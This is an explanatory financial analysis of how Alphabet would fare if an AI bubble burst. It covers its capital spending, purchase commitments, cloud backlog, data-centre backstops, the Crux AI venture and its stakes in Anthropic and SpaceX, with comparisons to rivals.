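Whether Alphabet's free cash flow stays positive depends more on its capital expenditure than on how its business performs. If it cut capital expenditure to $24.0bn a quarter, operating cash flow could fall by 43% before free cash flow turned negative. That cut wouldn't mean giving up on AI, because $24.0bn a quarter is $96bn a year, more than Alphabet spent in all of 2025.

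If Alphabet kept spending at the third-quarter rate while operating cash flow fell by 20%, it would need about $70bn a year from savings or investors. Savings as large as those it held at the end of 2025 would last about seven quarters, or less than a year if it spent at the planned fourth-quarter rate. A 20% fall would be severe but not extreme, as operating cash flow had already dropped 13% in a year while the business was growing.

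The test leaves out some effects that could make a crash worse or better. A company that stops building data centres has less capacity to sell later, so lower spending could eventually reduce operating cash flow. But chips and construction would probably become cheaper in a crash, so Google could build more for the same money.

### How fast Alphabet could cut its spending

The reassuring cases in the stress test assume that Alphabet can halve its spending at once, but contracts it has already signed would make this difficult. A purchase commitment is a promise to buy something later, such as chips, electricity or a building, and it doesn't appear as a debt on the balance sheet until the supplier delivers.

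Alphabet had $924.4bn of purchase commitments at the end of September 2026. The total was $811bn at the end of June, according to Chang (2026), in *Alphabet's purchase commitments surge past US$800 billion amid AI infrastructure expansion*. 华尔街见闻's *谷歌未来支出承诺飙升至8110亿美元*, relaying a Bloomberg report, said this was nearly $500bn more than three months earlier. Roughly two-thirds of the September total had therefore built up since the end of March, after the Davos interview in January.

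The full sum equals about five years of operating cash flow, but Alphabet doesn't have to pay it all soon. Sean broke down the figures in the quarterly filing:

| Commitment | Amount | When Alphabet pays |
|---|---|---|
| All purchase commitments | $924.4bn | $213.4bn within 12 months, the rest later |
| Part in contracts with more than a year left | $802.1bn | Mostly by 2031 for supply agreements, and until 2054 for some energy contracts |
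| Remainder, mainly open purchase orders | $122.3bn | Sooner, in most cases |
| Leases that haven't started, not included above | $130.5bn | Over terms of one to 26 years, starting between 2026 and 2031 |

The $213.4bn due within a year matters most in a crash. Spread evenly, it comes to $53.4bn a quarter, slightly more than Alphabet's capital expenditure in the third quarter. If all of it were unavoidable capital expenditure, Alphabet couldn't cut its spending below that level for a year. Free cash flow would then be about −$11.1bn a quarter, or −$19.5bn if operating cash flow also fell by 20%.

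That is too pessimistic. When the price or quantity in a contract can vary, Alphabet counts the most it could owe, so it may pay less. The total also includes television and video rights, electricity and parts for goods that Google will sell. Payments for these mostly reduce operating cash flow already, so subtracting them as capital expenditure would count them twice.

If a third of the $213.4bn is avoidable or isn't capital expenditure, Alphabet would have to spend about $35.6bn a quarter on building. It would have $6.7bn of free cash flow left each quarter if its business held up, and would be $1.7bn short if operating cash flow fell by 20%. The published figures don't show whether a third is the right share, but Alphabet held $126.8bn at the end of 2025 and could afford even the worst of these cases.

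Alphabet would find it easier to cut spending on servers than on buildings or energy. In 2025 about 60% of its investment in technical infrastructure went on servers and 40% on data centres and networking equipment. A company can put fewer servers in a finished building, but if it stops construction midway, it earns nothing from what it has already spent on the building. Alphabet's energy contracts run for three to 26 years and generally require it to pay for a minimum amount of power even if it uses less, with substantial fees for leaving early.

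Suppliers might agree to delay deliveries to keep a customer as large as Google. But if every large buyer asked for a delay at once, suppliers would have nobody else to sell to and more reason to enforce their contracts. Leases should be less of a problem. If Alphabet paid the $130.5bn evenly over 15 years, the annual cost would be $8.7bn, about 5% of its operating cash flow over the 12 months to September.

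It is harder to tell whether Google could cut faster than its largest rivals. Meta had $454.5bn of commitments it couldn't cancel, and Amazon had $159.6bn of agreements to buy property and equipment, plus $94.8bn for energy, digital content and software. Sean warns against comparing these totals directly. When prices vary, Amazon counts only the minimum it must pay, while Alphabet counts the maximum. Amazon also leaves out ordinary orders it can generally cancel. Alphabet had the least in leases still to start, at $130.5bn, compared with $164.9bn for Amazon and $355.7bn for Meta.

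Hassabis's belief that Google would do better than its rivals in a crash is therefore easier to defend when those rivals depend on outside funding. Shares in two such companies, CoreWeave and Nebius, fell much more than Alphabet's in the autumn sell-off. Amazon and Meta are profitable too, so Google's lead over them would depend more on how much of its spending it could still cancel.

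## What Google would lose or gain if other AI companies failed

When Hassabis said Google would be fine, he assumed that most of the losses from a burst bubble would fall on other companies and their investors. That assumption was less plausible by the autumn because, after the January 2026 interview, Google sold far more computing to AI companies and guaranteed more of their bills, and its stakes in them became much more valuable.

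| Link to other companies | Around the time of the interview | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog of contracted revenue | $155bn, September 2025 (cloud only) | $567.7bn, September 2026 |
| Backstops and guarantees | $22.6bn, December 2025 | $98.5bn, September 2026 |
| Inventory, mainly AI chips and phones | $2.4bn, December 2025 | $13.3bn, September 2026 |
| Stakes in private companies, and in SpaceX after it listed | $68.7bn, December 2025 | $225.6bn, June 2026 |

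Most of these figures come from Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its filing for the quarter to June, and from Rijo's account of the September filing. None of them is a forecast of what Google would lose. For example, a customer that fails may already have paid for part of its contract, and Google could rent the remaining capacity to another customer.

### Customers that run out of money

Google's cloud backlog grew fastest just after Hassabis spoke. Alphabet reported in its *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) that the backlog had nearly doubled in one quarter to more than $460bn, partly because it had begun to include contracts of a year or less. The backlog excludes contracts that customers can cancel, and in June Alphabet expected to turn just over half of it into revenue within two years.

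Anthropic has promised Google at least $121.3bn, which it owes whether or not it uses the computing capacity, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. That equals 21% of Google's September backlog, though the backlog may not have included all of it. Anthropic has also promised Amazon $110bn and Microsoft $44.9bn.

Anthropic's promise to pay regardless of use protects Google if Anthropic needs less computing than it expected, but not if Anthropic runs out of money. Sean points out that Anthropic pays only as Google delivers the capacity. Google therefore has to buy chips and prepare buildings before it receives most of the money.

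If a customer can't raise enough to pay, it will probably ask for a delay or a smaller contract first. Google can agree, insist on payment or stop the service. If the customer goes bankrupt, American law generally lets it abandon a contract like this, and Google would then have to claim damages alongside the other unsecured creditors.

Google's loss then depends on who else wants the capacity. Suppose a failed customer had promised to pay $10bn a year for five more years, and the capacity sits idle for a year before Google rents it out for $7bn a year. Google loses $10bn in the first year and $3bn in each of the next four, or $22bn of the $50bn. If computing is scarce, Google can find a new customer at the old price almost immediately and lose very little. But a crash severe enough to ruin Anthropic would probably also end the shortage.

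Google also provides some of the money that Anthropic spends on computing. Suppose Google invests $10bn in a customer, which spends all of it on cloud services that cost Google $6bn to provide. Google reports $10bn of revenue and a $4bn profit on the sale, but it has $6bn less cash and owns shares in the customer. If the customer fails, the shares are worthless and Google has lost $6bn overall.

Google has limited this risk. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Google can tie $30bn of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, so it need not keep investing if Anthropic's sales disappoint. Withholding the money would protect Google as a shareholder but hurt it as a supplier, because Anthropic would lose funding just when it was struggling to pay its cloud bills.

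### TPU systems and Crux AI

When Google sells complete TPU systems instead of renting them out, it moves much of the risk to the buyer. If computing prices halve after a customer has paid cash for a chip, the customer takes the loss, whereas Google takes the loss on a rented chip once the contract ends or the customer fails.

Google still carries some risk on these sales. Alphabet has to make allowances for returns and write down any inventory it can no longer sell for what it cost. If it had to write off half of its $13.3bn inventory, the $6.7bn charge would be about a sixth of its operating income for the third quarter. The real loss would probably be smaller, since Google could put unsold TPUs in its own data centres and order fewer new ones.

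Other companies borrow money to buy some of the chips. In June 2026 Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described a planned debt deal of about $36bn in which a separate company would buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps Google design and make the chips, would support their resale value for the lenders holding the safest debt. The lenders and Broadcom would lose money if Anthropic stopped paying.

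Rijo found that $42bn of Broadcom notes in the listing documents cover Anthropic's chip rent. The 9% interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. This helps Anthropic through a cash shortage, but at that rate $1bn of rent becomes a debt of about $1.54bn after five years.

Crux AI, Google's joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone, spreads the risk in a similar way. It rents out computing on TPUs. Bueno Rebolledo and Dey (2026) reported in *Google, Blackstone to launch AI cloud venture to meet data centre demand* that Blackstone would invest an initial $5bn to help bring 500 megawatts of capacity online in 2027. Blackstone holds a majority stake, according to The Next Web's *Blackstone takes the majority position in Google's new TPU cloud*.

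Ten banks then agreed to provide $22bn, according to BFM Bourse's *Blackstone et Alphabet obtiennent 22 milliards de dollars pour financer Crux AI*. By the end of November, Crux wanted to raise this to as much as $29bn, according to Faisal's (2026) *Blackstone-Backed Crux AI Seeks to Raise Its Google TPU Loan*. The chips and Crux's customer contracts secure the loan.

Crux's owners would lose their money before the banks did. With $5bn of equity and $22bn of debt, its assets could lose about 19% of their value before the banks lost anything. With $29bn of debt, the figure is about 15%. Google would lose its minority stake and whatever Crux had not yet paid on a $16.8bn contract. Rijo found that contract in Alphabet's backlog, where it makes up only 3% of the total.

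Crux may also come to depend on Meta, a much safer customer than a start-up. Meta was close to leasing about 375 megawatts from Crux for five years, or three-quarters of Crux's planned 2027 capacity, according to *Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Meta can pay from its profits, so the lease would survive a funding crisis among start-ups, though Meta might not renew it if demand for AI fell.

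### How a backstop works

A backstop is a promise to pay another company's lease or debt if that company can't. Google gives backstops because young cloud companies need large data centres but have little credit. When a developer seeks a loan to build one, the lender asks whether the tenant will still be paying rent in ten years. If the tenant is a three-year-old company with heavy debts, the lender may refuse or charge a high rate. Google promises to cover the rent if the tenant defaults, and the developer gets its loan.

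Google pays nothing unless the tenant stops paying rent. Suppose the rent is $200m a year for 15 years. At the start, Google could owe at most $3bn. After five years, the tenant has paid $1bn and the maximum has dropped to $2bn. If the tenant then fails, Google has to cover the remaining rent, but Alphabet can take over the lease, use the building itself or find another tenant. If it finds one at $120m a year, it loses $80m a year, or $800m over the remaining ten years.

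Under some conditions Google can instead pay a fee to end the obligation, and it may receive cash or shares that offset part of the cost. A backstop can help Google if it needs the space, because it gets a finished data centre without building one. But tenants are most likely to default when there is too much capacity, which is also when Google will have the least use for another building.

Alphabet's data-centre backstops rose from $16.9bn at the end of 2025 to $43.8bn in June. Alphabet also guarantees payments for equipment that its electricity suppliers have to order long in advance. These guarantees were $5.7bn at the end of 2025, according to EdgarTools' *Commitments and Contingencies*, and $7.6bn in June. Together, the backstops and guarantees came to $51.4bn in June. Rijo reported $98.5bn for September, nearly double the June total.

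In June Alphabet valued its liability on the data-centre backstops at $815m, or 1.9% of the most it could owe. This estimate comes from a model that accounts for the chance of default and Google's rights if one happens, and it may be too low for a crash. In the autumn, insuring CoreWeave's debt cost more than 12% a year. Google's tenants may be safer than CoreWeave, and the right to reuse a building is valuable, but investors had become much more worried about such companies since June.

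### Stakes that move profit without moving cash

Google's largest stakes are in Anthropic and SpaceX, the rocket company, which also has an AI division. When their value changes, Alphabet has to include the gain or loss in its profit even if it hasn't sold a share. The effect on its results for the third quarters of 2025 and 2026 was large:

| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
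| Operating income | $31.2bn | $40.6bn |
| Gain or loss on shareholdings | +$10.7bn | −$8.7bn |
| Net income | $35.0bn | $26.5bn |
| Correction for securities in the cash flow statement | −$10.9bn | +$9.0bn |
| Operating cash flow | $48.4bn | $42.3bn |

Alphabet's operating income rose by $9.3bn, but the result on its shareholdings worsened by $19.4bn, so net income fell. The cash flow statement starts with net income and removes non-cash gains and losses. As Rijo explains, Alphabet subtracted securities gains in 2025 and added losses back in 2026. These adjustments differ slightly from the shareholdings figure because they also cover bonds. Operating cash flow fell mainly because of the timing of payments.

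In the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet reported a $99.0bn gain on its shareholdings, of which only $278m came from shares it had sold. Net income reached $112.2bn, while free cash flow was negative. 凤凰网 linked both the shareholding gain and the loss in the following quarter to companies such as SpaceX and Anthropic.

A fall in the value of these stakes would therefore reduce Alphabet's reported profit far more than its ability to pay its bills. It would still matter, because the shares are part of the reserve Alphabet could draw on if it needed money, and a crash would make them worth less. In June, SpaceX shares made up $80.0bn of the $242.5bn that Alphabet reported as cash and marketable securities, and it couldn't freely sell them yet.

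Google's stakes in Anthropic and SpaceX could also lose value together. Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX about $1.25bn a month for computing, according to The State of AI, and PitchBook (2026) noted that either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic had to cancel to save money, SpaceX could quickly lose about $15bn a year in revenue.

The State of AI put Google's share of Anthropic at about 14%. At the $1.6tn valuation just after Anthropic's listing in November, that stake would be worth $224bn, and a 10% fall in the share price would cost Alphabet about $22bn in profit before tax. New shares have probably diluted the stake, so these figures may be lower. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google's $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026), Google also had an option to buy up to $10bn more at the listing price. Any purchase would reduce what Google had to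 provide under a separate financing agreement.

Reuters reported in April 2025 that Alphabet had also invested in SSI, the kind of company Hassabis warned about, but the report relied on an unnamed source and gave no amount. The investment note in Alphabet's June filing names SpaceX but not SSI, so the stake is plausible but unconfirmed. Even if Alphabet had supplied all of the $2bn SSI raised in April 2025, the loss would equal about four days of Alphabet's operating cash flow.

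The investment is therefore weak evidence that Google is in danger, but it shows that Alphabet was willing to take a small risk on a company without a product, perhaps partly to win a customer for its TPUs. Hassabis could reply that he runs a laboratory, not Alphabet's investments.

### How exposed OpenAI and Anthropic are

In January 2026, people who expected a crash to help Google, such as the UnHerd columnist Gavin Haynes, thought OpenAI and Anthropic might run out of money first. OpenAI was projecting a $14bn loss for the year and looking for a new funding round. In November 2025, Anthropic had promised to spend $30bn on Microsoft's cloud, two months after saying its revenue was running at just over $5bn a year. Both companies had to keep raising money from investors to cover computing costs that their revenue didn't yet cover.

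Anthropic's position then changed greatly. The first two rows below come from AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* and the third from Particle News. The revenue rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

| Date | Money raised | Valuation | Annual revenue rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $13bn | $183bn | Over $5bn |
| February 2026 | $30bn | $380bn | $14bn |
| By June 2026 | $65bn | About $965bn | Over $47bn |
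| November 2026, stock market listing | $93.5bn | About $1.6tn | Not given |

Between September and June, Anthropic's valuation rose about fivefold and its annualized revenue about ninefold, so the valuation fell from about 37 times revenue to about 21. Enthusiasm alone doesn't seem to explain the higher valuation, and the revenue growth makes Anthropic much less likely to fail than it seemed in January.

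But Anthropic's spending commitments have grown too. The $276.2bn it owes its three cloud suppliers is about seven times its sales in the year before the listing. The $188.5bn it raised in 2026 would cover about two-thirds of that. The Amazon contract runs until April 2036, so Anthropic doesn't have to pay everything at once, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Anthropic could survive a year or two without new investors, but it would need far more revenue to meet all of these commitments.

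Falling demand is therefore a greater danger to Google than a closed funding market. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cited a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% said AI had saved them less than 10% of their costs. An early investor in Anthropic told Axios that companies were starting to notice how much they spent on its models. The survey shows that many customers were disappointed, but it doesn't show that they had stopped paying, and Anthropic still completed its record listing five months later.

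By December OpenAI looked more exposed, because its revenue had stalled at about $50bn a year, well short of its target. In June, Axios had expected OpenAI to publish its own listing documents by the time Anthropic set a price (*Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). Several AI companies have since put off listings until 2027. A delay is riskier for a company that is missing its targets and spending heavily than for one that has just raised $93.5bn.

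### What Google could gain

Google would gain most from a failure if the failed company's customers still wanted AI. If OpenAI closed and a third of its $50bn a year in revenue moved to Google, Google would gain about $17bn a year, or 3% of Alphabet's revenue at the third-quarter rate. ChatGPT also competes with Google Search for people's questions, so its disappearance could help Google's advertising.

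Some of Anthropic's customers could switch easily. EconoTimes reported that 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces, where companies buy AI models through their existing cloud supplier. A business buying Anthropic's models through Google's cloud could move to Gemini without finding a new supplier. But Amazon and Microsoft would have the same advantage with their own cloud customers, and open models that anyone can download would attract some of the rest.

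Fear that other AI companies might fail could bring Google customers before any of them did. A hospital or bank that plans to use an AI model for ten years has a reason to choose a supplier that will probably still exist. Google can promise that more convincingly than most start-ups, though it has closed many of its own products.

A crash would also make researchers cheaper to hire. Rivals with less money could no longer offer packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and people at failed start-ups would need jobs. But Google pays staff partly in shares, which would probably fall too. Alphabet granted 114 million share awards in the first half of 2026, at an average of $292.21 each. Its shares closed at about $284 on 29 October, which means many of those awards had already lost value.

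After the dot-com crash, Google was a small company with money in the bank, and other companies' failures let it hire engineers and rent data-centre space cheaply. It would be harder for Google to benefit from failures now because it has already agreed to buy so much equipment, and lower chip prices mostly help companies that haven't ordered yet.

Regulators might limit the gains as well. In 2024 an American court ruled that Google had broken competition law in online search. When the judge chose the remedies a year later, he cited new competition from AI chatbots as a reason for restraint. The government appealed in February 2026, according to Alphabet's filing. If its main AI rivals disappeared, Google would lose one of its best arguments against tougher remedies and would probably struggle to get permission to buy what was left of them.

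### Small start-ups or the largest customers

If only the start-ups Hassabis criticised failed, it would barely affect Google. The six companies whose seed rounds took place before his interview had raised about $6.6bn in total by the end of January. If they had spent all of it on Google's cloud over two years, Google would have received $3.3bn a year, less than 3% of its cloud revenue at the third-quarter rate. Google might even benefit by hiring their best researchers.

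Failures among larger companies would affect Google very differently:

| What fails | What Google could lose | What it could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Small start-ups without products | A few cloud contracts and small investments | Researchers |
| OpenAI | Some of the value of its other AI stakes, as investors take fright | Users, business customers and less competition for Search |
| Anthropic | Up to $121.3bn in contracts and probably its most valuable stake | Business customers, if they still want AI |
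| Demand for AI in general | All of the above, plus sales to healthy customers | Cheap staff and equipment, but few new customers |

Anthropic's failure would be the worst of the single-company cases. If its $121.3bn were due evenly over five years, Google would lose about $24bn a year. If every company with a Google backstop failed too, and Google had to pay the full $98.5bn over ten years, that would add about $10bn a year. The combined $34bn a year would equal 19% of Alphabet's operating cash flow in the 12 months to September, close to the 20% fall in the earlier stress test, which Alphabet could survive.

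That estimate is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that Google would find no other use for any of the computing capacity or buildings. Much of Anthropic's money is for capacity that Google has yet to deliver, so losing it would partly mean slower growth rather than a drop from today's level. But the estimate leaves out the other effects of a collapse in AI demand. Other cloud customers would cut their orders, start-ups would stop buying advertisements, and Google would have far more data centres than it needed.

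The cause of a failure may matter more to Google than the size of the company that fails. If Anthropic failed because investors stopped funding it while customers still wanted its models, those customers would need another supplier, and Google could serve some of them with Gemini on the chips Anthropic had used. If it failed because businesses had decided that AI wasn't worth the money, Google would lose a customer and find few others to replace it.
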